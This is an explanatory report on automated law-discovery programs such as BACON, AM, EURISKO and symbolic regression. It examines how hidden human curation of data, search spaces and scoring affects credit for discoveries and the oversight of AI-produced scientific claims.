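# What automated law-discovery systems reveal about overseeing AI-generated science

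## What does a program do when it discovers a law?

Automated law discovery uses computer programs to find formulas or principles that summarise or explain scientific data. A typical program takes a table of measurements, tries many candidate formulas and returns the one that fits best by some measure. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s and applied them to physics, chemistry, biology, astronomy and the social sciences.

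Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, credits Herbert Simon with proposing in 1966 that a computer could search for laws much as it searches for moves in a game. Early successes were DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra, and Langley's own BACON, which recovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published Eureqa, which generated formulas by mutation and crossover, and another group reported Adam, a robot that ran its own experiments on yeast. Since 2024, "AI scientist" systems built from language models have carried out studies from idea to written paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, observe that in most of this work people designed the machine's workflow in advance. In their own experiment, they gave groups of AI agents a scope,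 papers and computing tools but no scientific ideas, and the agents produced results faster than the two researchers could review them.

How much human preparation goes into an apparent discovery? Can people check what the newest systems produce? How should people treat a claim when no one can reproduce the work behind it? The answers matter for oversight, which here means the arrangements people use to decide which AI-produced claims to trust, publish and act on.

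### Five things a person supplies

In Langley's general definition, a program is given data, knowledge of the field and a space of candidate laws, and must find candidates that describe or explain the observations. The space is usually far too large to list, so the program starts from a simple formula, applies operators that turn it into other formulas, rates each one and stops when it meets some criterion. People have to choose five inputs before the program can run: the variables, the data, the search space, the scoring rule, and the rule for stopping and reporting.

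A spring on a hook can illustrate all five. Someone hangs weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 newtons from it and records stretches of 2.1, 3.9, 6.1, 7.9 and 10.0 centimetres. The law here is Hooke's law, that stretch is proportional to load. For this spring, the stretch in centimetres is about twice the load in newtons.

The experimenter chose the variables. The table omits the room's temperature and the spring's age, and it records the spring's stretch rather than its total length. If the unloaded spring is 12 centimetres long, the total lengths run from 14.1 to 22.0 centimetres, and dividing length by load gives 14.1 for the first reading and 4.4 for the last, so the ratio is not constant. Subtracting the resting length takes a little knowledge of physics, and a person did it before the program started.

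The data also reflect the experimenter's choices. A heavy enough load permanently deforms a spring, and the straight line bends. An experimenter who stops at 5 newtons won't see this. The experimenter may also have averaged repeated measurements or thrown out one that looked wrong.

The search space is the set of all answers the program can propose. A program that can only multiply and divide will find the constant ratio of stretch to load. If the data give total length instead of stretch, the program cannot express the law, because the law then requires addition.

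The scoring rule, called the fitness function in programs that breed formulas, then ranks the candidates. Closeness to the readings is not enough on its own because, as Desmond (2025) points out in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, a polynomial of degree N − 1 can fit any N data points perfectly. For the spring, a fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five readings, while "twice the load" misses four of them by a millimetre. At 7 newtons, though, the polynomial predicts a stretch of about 25 centimetres and the simple rule predicts 14. So the score also has to penalize complexity, and somebody has to decide how heavily.

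Last, somebody decides when the program stops and what to report. The program might stop at the first formula that comes within a millimetre of every reading, or run for an hour and return a list. Many programs return the most accurate formula at each level of complexity and leave a person to choose among them, which they may do by eye, by a preferred length or by performance on held-back data. Desmond warns that these procedures have no rigorous justification and "may radically alter the outcome". An experimenter who tries ten springs and reports only the one that gives the straightest line also shapes the result, just as one who picks the formula does.

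Together, these choices are curation, and they are hidden curation when the published account of a discovery leaves them out. Human scientists also have to make these choices to run any experiment. The difficulty is deciding how much credit for a discovery belongs to the program. Langley notes that existing discovery programs rely on their developers to encode the inputs, so a program that finds equations is often given the categories and qualitative relations that a scientist would have had to work out first.

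### Symbolic regression and the number of formulas

In ordinary regression, such as fitting a line to the spring readings, a person picks the form, stretch = a × load + b, and the computer finds a and b. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well as the numbers. This keeps the user from imposing the wrong form on the data, but it makes the search much harder. A program can nudge a constant from 2.0 to 2.1 and check whether the fit improves, but it can't turn a plus sign into a times sign in small steps.

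Programs usually store a formula as a tree whose nodes are operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. A common measure of complexity is the number of nodes. The formula a × load has three, and a straight line with an intercept has five. The count depends on how the formula is written. *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (Desmond, 2026) gives the example of (a + x)², which has four nodes if squaring is one of the permitted operations and eleven when multiplied out.

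The number of possible trees grows quickly with their size. With one variable, one constant and the four operations of arithmetic, there are 16 formulas with a single operation, 256 with two, 5,120 with three and 114,688 with four, if x + a and a + x count separately. *Symbolic Regression via Control Variable Genetic Programming* (2023) gives a general upper bound. For m variables, o kinds of operation and trees of up to l nodes, the number grows at most in proportion to 4(m + 1)o raised to the power (l − 1)/2. The 4 comes from the possible shapes of the tree, the o from the choice of operation at each branching point, and the m + 1 from the choice of a variable or a constant at each tip. In the one-variable case, 4(m + 1)o is 32, and each further operation multiplies the total by a factor that approaches 32. With five variables, the factor approaches 96.

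Removing duplicates reduces these totals but doesn't stop their growth. Desmond's catalogue of one-variable formulas contains 77,053 distinct ones of up to ten nodes when the operations are basic arithmetic, inverses and powers. Adding square roots, squares and exponentials brings the total to 628,400 at only nine nodes. A full list of longer formulas is impractical. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) counts about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label the 40-node tree of the longest equation in a standard benchmark with the benchmark's variables and operations. A computer testing a billion a second would need some 300,000 times the age of the universe to try them all, and the count excludes trees of other shapes. The general problem is also NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable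 as the problem grows.

Every system therefore has to leave out most formulas, and the designer decides how. One approach is to search a small space completely. Desmond's exhaustive method does this for formulas of up to about ten nodes, which takes around 200 hours of processor time. That time grows exponentially, so even a far larger computer would add barely one more node. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) also keeps the list finite, using a grammar that limits the size of expressions. The alternative is to sample a larger space, where the program may miss the answer. Desmond compared the exhaustive method with five sampling or otherwise partial methods on 100,000 noiseless points from a bell curve. Only one of the five found the bell curve, in a needlessly long form. The test covers a single simple dataset, and Desmond works on the winning method, but it shows that a failed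 search is weak evidence that no good formula exists.

Ibata and colleagues shrink the search space by assuming that a physical law in many variables often splits into parts that each depend on only a few. Their program tests for such splits and solves the parts separately, and it was the first to recover all 120 noiseless equations in the benchmark. The person collecting the data can also do part of the search, by varying one quantity at a time and holding the rest fixed. *Symbolic Regression via Control Variable Genetic Programming* shows that, for some families of formulas, this makes the work grow linearly rather than exponentially with the number of variables.

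Users of symbolic regression still choose the vocabulary from which the program builds formulas, so Desmond goes too far in writing that the method removes confirmation bias because the user no longer has to choose the formula. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023), a study of the early universe, treats the choice of vocabulary as a prior assumption that an analysis must take into account, for instance by repeating the search with several vocabularies. A better scoring rule does not remove this dependence on the user's choice. Desmond's rule measures how briefly a formula and its errors can encode the data, and under that rule tan(x) scores better than sin(x)/cos(x) only if someone has included tan in the vocabulary. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* also notes, in defence of restricting the search, that formulas across a range of physical problems are usually short enough for an exhaustive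 search to reach. The bias towards short formulas that people build into these programs may therefore be a good bet in physics.

### Rediscovery and new discovery

A program makes a rediscovery when it finds a law its builders already knew, and a new discovery when it finds one nobody knew. The 120 benchmark equations and the textbook laws that the early programs became known for finding are all rediscoveries.

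Rediscovery is useful because researchers can grade the program against a known answer. Langley therefore recommends simulated worlds with known laws, where researchers can count how many parts of a law the system got right and how many observations it needed. A success shows that the search works when people set it up this way, but not that the system could have set itself up. Someone who knows Hooke's law and prepares the spring data will record stretch rather than length, stop before the spring deforms permanently, and include multiplication in the list of operations. They may do this without intending to help, because they already know which details matter. The program's first users in an unexplored field would not know this.

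When a program discovers a previously unknown law, we need not suspect that knowledge of the answer shaped the preparation, though people may have done just as much preparation as for a known law. Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* describes one such case. In 2017 Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo ran their unpublished symbolic regression program on measurements of dividing cells from the biophysicist Xavier Trepat, who had recorded shapes, forces and a dozen other characteristics. Within minutes it returned a short equation that used cell size multiplied by the pressure from neighbouring cells, and predicted division ten times more accurately than size or any other single variable. The biologists had not seen this pattern, but they had decided what to measure, and both quantities in the equation came from their table.

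The team did not think reviewers would accept an answer from an unknown algorithm, so they ran a second analysis designed to arrive at the same formula. They tested hundreds of pairs of variables by hand and published that analysis in 2018. Readers could not examine the search that had first found the formula until the pair described their program in 2020.

### Verification, reproduction and replication

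This report distinguishes between reproduction, replication and verification. Scientific fields use the first two terms in contradictory ways. The definitions here follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Reproduction means repeating the original procedure with the same materials and getting the same result. For a computation, that means using the same data, code and conditions. Replication means testing the same claim with new data. Verification is broader and means checking, by any method, that a claim is true.

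Reproducing the spring result means running the same program with the same settings on the same five readings, while replicating it means hanging fresh weights and measuring again. Reproduction alone can mislead, because if the ruler was misprinted, every run will give the same wrong formula. Conversely, people can sometimes verify a result even though they cannot repeat the process that found it. This case is less familiar but more important for what AI systems now produce.

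Mathematicians have long been used to checking a result without repeating the search that produced it. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in October 1903, Frank Nelson Cole worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the blackboard, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 by hand and got the same number. He later said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". His audience could not have repeated that work, but they didn't need to, because the multiplication showed that the factors were correct.

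The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is the same situation on a much larger scale. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof). There was no paper for humans to read, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Dozens of people repeated the check by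 compiling the code, and they obtained the same proof file.

Nobody has reproduced the search, and it is hard to see how anyone could. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes recent months of work with Anthropic's model Claude. He says he steered towards a combination of two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude then outpaced him near the end. The letter contains no procedure that a reader could run again. The proof stands regardless, but the Lean check does not settle how much of it to credit to Alpöge's steering.

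Claims are easier to check in mathematics, because a proof contains the evidence for its result. An equation for cell division has to be tested on new cells, which costs money, and each test covers only the cells and conditions in it. When a claim rests on an experiment too expensive to repeat, a record of how the system reached it may be the only evidence reviewers can examine.

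## How did BACON find Kepler's third law, and what was it given?

Under Kepler's third law, D³/P² is the same for every planet, where D is the planet's average distance from the Sun and P is its period, the time it takes to complete an orbit. Johannes Kepler published the law in 1619, after about seventeen years of work on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations. In the late 1970s Pat Langley wrote BACON, a program that could find the same formula in a few steps from a table of distances and periods. It was named after Francis Bacon, the philosopher who wanted a method for drawing laws out of observations. Langley developed it with Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow into a series of programs, BACON.1 to BACON.6.

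### Three rules and three invented planets

BACON looks for a law connecting two quantities by following three rules, which Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, state in roughly these terms:

- If the values of two terms rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, compute their product.
- If a term is nearly constant, report that as a law.

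Each ratio or product becomes a new column in the table, and the rules apply to it just as they do to the measured columns. The program can therefore build squares and cubes without a rule for powers.

The simplest demonstration uses three planets that don't exist.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

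D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is 1 for every planet. It then applies the third rule and reports a law.

The example comes from *Scientific Discovery*, the 1987 book in which the four researchers collected their work. Later copies of the table disagree. Albrecht Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery*, a long critique of the program, prints the sines of three angles in the D/P column and labels the last column D³/P, whose values would be 1, 8 and 27. Miller and Banerjee (2025) rebuilt the program in a modern language for *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, and they print the correct values, given above. They also show an indirect route through D²/P² that reaches the same constant.

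The rules leave very little to search. In Miller and Banerjee's version, a complexity limit just high enough to admit Kepler's law allows only ten possible relations between distance (D) and period (P). The planetary data were also invented. The distances are the squares of 1, 2 and 3 and the periods are the cubes of the same numbers, so D³ always equals P². Heeffer quotes the book's acknowledgement that the data "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly".

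Heeffer adds that P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10 fits the three planets just as well. He infers that the program found Kepler's law instead because its designers had set up the rules to find it. But a quadratic can pass through any three such points, so the example mostly shows that three planets are too few to identify the law. A quadratic alternative fails for real planets, since one fitted to Earth, Jupiter and Saturn gives Mercury a year of about minus 28 days.

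His suspicion about the rules has better support elsewhere. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) say in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* that they debugged the first versions of BACON mainly on Kepler's third law, Ohm's law and Snell's law of refraction, all of which appear on its list of rediscoveries. A program's success on the cases used to debug it is weak evidence that it would succeed on others. But the same article describes how BACON found Joseph Black's law for the temperature of a mixture, which its builders did not have in mind at the start. So they had not tailored the rules to a single answer.

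### Six real planets

In *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, Langley (1979) introduced a version that worked from less convenient numbers. For each of the six planets known to Kepler, BACON.3 received the distance from the Sun, D, and a series of angles showing how far round the Sun the planet had moved. It fitted a straight line to the angles, whose slope, s, is the planet's speed in degrees per day (4.091 for Mercury, 0.986 for Earth, 0.033 for Saturn). The program then computed Ds, D²s and finally D³s², which the published table gives as 0.971 for all six planets. Since s is 360 divided by the period in days, a constant D³s² is another form of Kepler's third law.

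Measured values never agree exactly, so someone has to decide how much they can vary and still count as constant. Miller and Banerjee give the example of 0.80, 0.95 and 1.25, which count as constant if each value may differ from the mean by up to 30 percent, but not if the limit is 15 percent. They also report that, by Langley's standard, the program has found a law if any combination of such settings leads to it. This standard is generous, because only someone who already knows the law can tell which combination worked.

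BACON.3 did more of the work than BACON.1, since it had to calculate each planet's speed before it could look for the law. But people had still done much of the preparation. The angles it was given were those an observer on the Sun would see, whereas Brahe observed from a moving Earth. Heeffer could find no table of such angles in the book where Kepler announced the law. The angles also form a straight line when plotted against time only if each planet moves at a steady speed, but under Kepler's second law a planet's speed varies.

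*Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) has a fuller table for BACON.4, with periods in days and distances in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun. It introduces the table as data that "might have been gathered by Kepler". The last column, D³/P² multiplied by a million, is 7.50 for all six planets. To four decimal places, it is 7.5000 for five of them and 7.4956 for Earth, whose distance is 1 by definition. Measurements from Kepler's time do not agree that well. His own distances from 1618, listed by Heeffer, give values from 7.42 to 7.55 with the same periods. So somebody, perhaps the compiler of a source used for the paper, probably calculated the table's distances from the law.

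The article does not mention this, so it looks like hidden curation. It made little difference to the result, though. Kepler's distances all give values within 1 percent of their average, so a program with a 1 percent margin would have reported the same law from them.

### Laws with more variables, and properties nobody measured

BACON.3 also introduced levels of description, a way to build a law with many variables out of laws with two. Simon and colleagues illustrate it with the ideal gas law. The program holds the amount of gas n at 1 and the temperature T at 300, varies the pressure p, and finds that p times the volume V is always 2,496. It stores that result as a single new data point. It repeats this at other temperatures and finds that pV/T is always 8.32. It then varies n and finds that pV/nT is always 8.32.

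A person tells the program which variables it may control, which values to try, and in what order to vary them. The order can determine whether the program finds the law, as Langley and Zytkow show with Black's law. If 1 unit of water at 20 degrees is mixed with a mass M of water at 40 degrees, the mixture settles at 20(1 + 2M)/(1 + M). BACON's rules cannot find that formula, so the program fails if it varies the masses first. If it varies the temperatures first, the relations are all linear and it finds the whole law. In the published runs the temperatures always came first. Langley and Zytkow disclosed this while describing a successor called FAHRENHEIT, which sets a troublesome variable aside and returns to it later. The user therefore no longer has to get the order right in cases like this one.

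BACON.4 could also handle columns that contain names instead of numbers, by inferring a property for each named thing. For example, someone might connect five blocks, A to E, in pairs with a spring and release each pair. When A is paired with B, C, D and E, the ratios of accelerations are 1.20, 0.80, 1.60 and 1.80. The program stores these numbers as values of a new property of B, C, D and E, which only relabels the data. When B is then paired with C, D and E, the ratios are 0.667, 1.33 and 1.50, each 0.833 times the stored number for that block. The definition of the property didn't guarantee this constant ratio. The new property behaves like mass, and with it the program can state the law of conservation of momentum.

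This is the best answer in BACON's record to the charge that people supplied every term in its laws, although they did help by telling the program that the blocks were interchangeable. In *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, Alai (2004) objects that the program identifies such properties only through the effects they are supposed to explain, as in the old joke that opium makes people sleep because of its sleep-inducing power. Langley and Zytkow had already partly answered this by writing that the numbers begin as a definition but later experiments can contradict them. That is true of the blocks, because B and C could have produced any ratio. Alai is still right that the program has no theory of what mass is or why it should matter.

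### The sine law and Ptolemy's table

Light bends when it passes from air into water. Under Snell's law, the sine of the incoming angle divided by the sine of the refracted angle is constant for a given pair of materials, with both angles measured from the perpendicular. The astronomer Ptolemy compiled tables of refraction in the 160s AD, but the mathematician Ibn Sahl, working in Baghdad, gave a geometrical form of the law only around 984. Thomas Harriot found it independently around 1602. Much of the difficulty was in thinking to use sines, or the equivalent lengths in a diagram.

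Simon and colleagues state that BACON.4's data were the sines of the angles, and a note in the 1987 book reads "we simply told the system to examine the sines". With the sines in the table, finding the law takes a single division. They said that BACON.5 arrived at the sine on its own, but Heeffer points out that it received the lengths of two sides of a right triangle, whose ratio is the sine. BACON.6, described in *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984), coped better with noise, but the user had to specify which forms of law to consider, such as sin(y) = ax + b.

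BACON.4's refraction table, in which the program found a constant ratio, also contains values that nobody could have measured. In Heeffer's copy, a ray with a sine of 0.866 in vacuum has a sine of 1.152 in water, but no angle has a sine greater than 1. Although Heeffer's copying is unreliable, a slip is unlikely here because all three water rows show the same ratio of about 0.75. The true ratio is about 1.33, so it seems that someone calculated the rows from the law and inverted the ratio.

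According to the 1987 book, scientists before Snell had essentially the same data as BACON and went wrong by accepting loose fits. Heeffer tested this against Ptolemy's table for light passing from air into water. The last column here shows the values Snell's law predicts for a ratio of 1.333.

| Angle in air (degrees) | Ptolemy's angle in water | Snell's law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
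| 30 | 22.5 | 22.0 |
| 40 | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| 50 | 35.0 | 35.1 |
| 60 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 70 | 45.5 | 44.8 |
| 80 | 50.0 | 47.6 |

If n is the angle in air in tens of degrees, the formula (33n − n²)/4 gives all eight of Ptolemy's values exactly. Replacing 33 with 29 gives his whole table for air to glass, and 39 gives the one for water to glass. The formula works because the steps between successive values shrink by exactly half a degree each time: 7.5, 7.0, 6.5 and so on. Real measurements don't follow such a regular pattern, so somebody adjusted the data. Heeffer thinks the table follows a Babylonian custom of building astronomical tables from steadily shrinking steps, while an earlier editor suspected that a later Greek or Arabic writer had altered it.

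A program that searches for regularities would have found the pattern that the tidying created. Heeffer believes that BACON.3 would have missed the quadratic because it looked for straight lines, and that an early BACON.5 with a curve-fitting module would have caught it. But the simpler rules may have been enough. Because the two angles rise together, the rules would compute their ratio, and the angle in water divided by the angle in air falls in an exact straight line, from 0.8 to 0.775, 0.75 and eventually 0.625. Stricter error limits, the remedy the 1987 book proposes for loose fits, would have made matters worse, because the false law fits Ptolemy's table exactly while the true one misses by more than two degrees at the steepest angle.

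Kepler used a version of the table by the medieval scholar Witelo, noticed the constant half-degree change, and wrote in 1604 that Witelo must have adjusted his observations to put them in order. He could suspect this because he had ideas about what measurements look like and how light ought to behave, whereas BACON had only the table's columns.

Kepler approached refraction differently from BACON. He drew rays entering a vessel of water, guessed that some pair of lines in the diagram kept a constant ratio, and eliminated eleven candidates by geometry or by comparison with the table. He never tried the right pair. Heeffer thinks later discoverers succeeded by the same method, and he outlines a program that would generate such ratios. If both lines must start from the same point, the program has only nine ratios to test. Heeffer took that restriction from Kepler's habits, but he also knew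 that the correct ratio satisfies it, so his program is open to the same complaint he makes about BACON.

### Who chose distance and period?

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter raised a broader objection in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992). Looking for a relation first requires deciding which features of a situation to represent, and in what form. They argued that this was the hard part of discovery and that BACON's creators had done it for the program, which received only the planets' distances and periods.

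This objection would hold even if the measurements were perfectly accurate. Kepler had many other quantities to choose from, and he spent years on some that led nowhere. In 1596 he tried to explain the spacing of the planets by nesting the five regular solids inside one another, and in 1599 he tried musical proportions. Whoever cut the table down to two columns had already done part of the search, and we can calculate roughly how much.

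In 2026 the sociologist of science Harry Collins applied a similar argument to present-day AI in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He writes that BACON found a pattern "in data that already fitted Kepler's Laws" and did not collect data or work from raw data. He thinks computers can make real discoveries once people agree on what counts as data, and that much of science consists of reaching that agreement.

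Parts of this argument are too strong. Kepler did not collect most of his data either, since it was Brahe's. Any good measurements of the planets will fit Kepler's law, because the law is true. Collins's stronger point is that scientists have to separate data from noise. Ptolemy's table is a good example, because anyone using it had to stop trusting it before they could make progress.

Simon's side offered an experiment in reply. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave fourteen people the planets' distances and periods as two unlabeled columns of numbers, without saying where the figures came from, and recorded them as they looked for a law. Four found that the period varies as the 3/2 power of the distance, which is Kepler's third law, and a fifth came very close.

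The result supports Simon's view that people can get from these columns to the law by ordinary problem solving, though the step is not trivial, since most participants failed. But it supports Chalmers, French and Hofstadter at least as much. Kepler had Brahe's observations for seventeen years before he found the law. If more than a quarter of the participants could find it in a laboratory once they had the right two columns, then most of Kepler's difficulty probably wasn't in getting from those columns to the law. Fourteen people is a small sample, and the experiment did not include the comparison that would settle the matter, in which participants have to pick the two relevant columns out of a dozen.

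### What the authors claimed for the program

BACON's developers disclosed the main choices described here, except that somebody seems to have calculated the planetary distances. They reported in the 1981 article that the program received sines, and in the 1987 book that the first three planets were invented. They also said that the program covers only part of science. Simon and colleagues list gathering data, designing experiments and inventing instruments among the things it does not do. In the 1987 book, the developers guess that inducing laws from data might take up 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time, which would mean BACON leaves out at least nine tenths of the work. Heeffer finds even 1 percent too high, given how rarely anyone discovers a quantitative law.

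How much the criticisms matter depends on what Langley and colleagues are taken to have claimed. Their most modest claim was that a few general rules are enough to get from a prepared table to a law. They described their goal this way in 1984 and said they were not trying to explain historical details. None of the objections contradicts this claim, and Heeffer accepts it. A narrow set of rules can even be an advantage. Miller and Banerjee's rebuilt program recovered the correct form of Ohm's law from 27 noisy data points, while PySR, a modern symbolic regression program, did so only when there was no noise. However, Ohm's law is the kind of law that BACON's rules suit.

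BACON's developers also claimed at times to be explaining how scientists had made their discoveries. Bradshaw and colleagues called Kepler's third law "a product of pure Baconian induction". Heeffer's evidence seriously weakens that claim, above all for the sine law, where the program's data, method and version of the law differ from the historical ones. His case is weaker for the third law. Kepler did not explain how he reached it. He recorded only that it occurred to him on 8 March 1618, that he rejected it after a miscalculation, and that he accepted it on 15 May. Heeffer concludes from Kepler's other work that he started from a mathematical proportion and then checked it against the data. That is plausible, but Heeffer has no direct evidence for it. In any case, Langley and Zytkow had conceded by 1988 that the programs "do not fare well as detailed historical models".

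The remaining claim, that BACON makes discoveries, is the one that matters for judging later systems. In 1981, Simon and colleagues wrote that neither BACON nor AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that proposed mathematical concepts, had found anything unknown to science. Until such a program did, they wrote, a critic could always say that its programmers had supplied the necessary knowledge. They knew of "no formal procedure" for testing that charge, and suggested examining each program closely for assumptions that its builders had put in to get a particular result. They examined both programs and judged them reasonably free of such assumptions. That seems fair for BACON's rules, but most of the help BACON received was in its tables, so reading the program would not reveal it.

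## What did critics find inside AM and Eureqa?

AM was the other program that Simon and colleagues examined in 1981 and judged reasonably free of built-in answers. Douglas Lenat wrote it at Stanford for his doctorate. It explored pure mathematics, so nobody could have helped it by tidying measurements. Any hidden help had to be in the concepts and rules Lenat gave it, and later critics looked there. Eureqa, which Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published 33 years after AM, searched for formulas in measured data, as BACON had. Its critics focused on the scoring rule.

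### From sets to prime numbers

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program, also called AM, that starts with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as equality, union and deletion. These do not include number or proof. Each concept is a record with about 25 slots for its definition, examples, generalizations, worth and so on, most of them blank at the start. About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, guide how the program fills them. Some propose tasks or carry them out, while others define new concepts or rate how interesting a concept is. AM keeps the tasks on a list called the agenda, along with the reasons for doing each one. It takes the task with the best reasons, carries it out, adds any new tasks that result, and repeats.

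When ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, one of AM's heuristics suggests that a looser version of the test might be more interesting. AM looked for examples of equal sets, found very few, and loosened equality into "has the same length as", which is close to the idea of number. From there it reached the counting numbers, multiplication, factors and primes. It then looked at when p + q = r if all three are prime. Either p or q has to be 2, so the other two primes differ by 2, which led AM to define prime pairs, such as 11 and 13. It also conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, though Lenat had not designed it to prove anything. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that AM reached hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems in one hour.

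Lenat reported that AM reached several notions that were new to him, though he did not claim that it had found any mathematics on its own that was new to everyone. AM investigated the primes, which have the fewest divisors, and numbers with unusually many divisors, which Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied in 1915. Lenat could not have deliberately steered AM to ideas he had never met. In his experiments, AM withstood many kinds of deliberate detuning, and it was almost as productive in plane geometry when he added a couple of dozen concepts from that field. A few starting concepts, such as equality, greatly affected what it did.

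Lenat's proposed method of collecting heuristics is more troubling. He would work backwards from many past discoveries and write a new rule whenever one was missing. His example is a rule that leads to the primes. If a function turns members of A into members of B, and B has an order, the rule is to look at the members of A that go to the extremes of B. When the function lists a number's divisors, and the lists are ordered by length, this rule picks out the primes. The rule is general, but rules collected this way will tend to lead back to the discoveries they came from. Lenat himself accepted that an author who already knows an idea may unintentionally write heuristics that lead to it.

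### A rule that AM used once

In *AM*, a case study in research method, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that Lenat's program was impressive but that he had not explained it clearly, leaving its techniques "somewhat obscure". They complained that AI researchers were building "large impressive-looking programs" without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left others no stable base to build on. In *Learning from am*, Ritchie (1991) added that AM's behaviour had proved difficult to replicate or extend, and that very little work had built on it.

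Ken Haase at MIT partly rebuilt AM and its successor EURISKO, at first by following Lenat's descriptions closely. His analysis based on that work, *Discovery Systems* (1987), credits a single heuristic, CANONIZE, with the step from set theory to numbers.

Lenat gave AM a test for equal lists, and AM had its own looser test for lists of the same size. CANONIZE takes two such tests and looks for a way to rewrite lists so that any two lists pass the looser test exactly when their rewritten versions pass the stricter one. Replacing every element with the same token achieves this. The lists (a, b, c) and (x, y, z) both become (T, T, T), while a list of two becomes (T, T). The rewritten lists are tallies, and AM could then define addition and multiplication on them.

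Haase reports that AM used CANONIZE only for this step and argues that AM could not have used it again. The code recognized only a handful of groupings, those that come from small changes to lists such as adding, deleting or reordering elements, and the tallies it produced had no structure for it to work on further. All of AM's number theory therefore depended on one rule that sounded general but in practice fitted only one case. This is the most damaging detail anyone found in AM, and readers could not have inferred it from Lenat's headline figure of 250 heuristics.

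Haase also points out that AM produced only a class of tallies, which Lenat named "Numbers". This objection matters less, because tallies add and multiply like numbers, whatever they are called. Haase concedes that someone might dismiss it as merely philosophical.

Haase's account of how AM reached the primes also differs from Lenat's summary. In Haase's version, AM found that some factorizations were pairs, made a concept of those factorizations, and looked at which numbers had them. AM might have been able to reach the primes either way, but Haase and Lenat credit different heuristics. Haase gives a simpler account of how AM reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM restricted addition to primes and found that the results were the even numbers.

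### Heuristics, LISP or a crowded search space?

In his thesis, Lenat credited AM's success to its heuristics. He then built EURISKO to discover new heuristics in the way AM had discovered new concepts, but this turned out to be much harder than he expected. In the paper *EURISKO*, he instead concludes that AM had worked because he had written its concepts in the programming language LISP. AM was in effect making small changes to short pieces of LISP code, and LISP is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to the code for one useful concept often gave the code for another.

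The loosening of equality is a good example. A typical LISP test for equal lists compares the first elements, then applies itself to the rest of each list. Without the comparison, it only checks whether both lists end at the same point, which makes it a test for equal length.

When EURISKO made the same kinds of change to heuristics, the new rules were almost always useless, so Lenat designed a language that splits each heuristic across dozens of slots. Small changes in this language usually produce something meaningful. He acknowledged that he and his colleagues had engineered this fit between language and subject "partly by design and partly by evolution". EURISKO could also modify the code that controlled its own search, but this always caused bugs.

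Lenat and Brown developed the argument about representation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, printed in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on the pages directly after Ritchie and Hanna's critique. They conceded that the heuristics could not explain AM's success without the language. They had presented a first version at a conference in 1983, a year before the critique appeared, so they were not simply retreating under criticism.

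Not everyone accepted the new explanation. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, Dietterich (1987) counted three explanations that Lenat and his co-authors had given for AM's success and eventual failure, none of them rigorously tested. The first was heuristics, the second was the fit with LISP, and the third was the program's lack of common knowledge about the world, which was supposed to explain why it stopped making discoveries.

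Dietterich suspected that AM's operations for making concepts produced a space so dense with interesting mathematics that a program could have tried everything with a manageable amount of extra work. As evidence, he cited a set of operators by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon. Applied by brute force, they rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more, without any changes to the code inside the starting concepts. If Dietterich was right, most of the credit belongs to whoever chose the operators. But Shen presumably knew which concepts AM had found when he chose his operators, so his result shows that a well-chosen search space can be enough, not that AM's heuristics did nothing.

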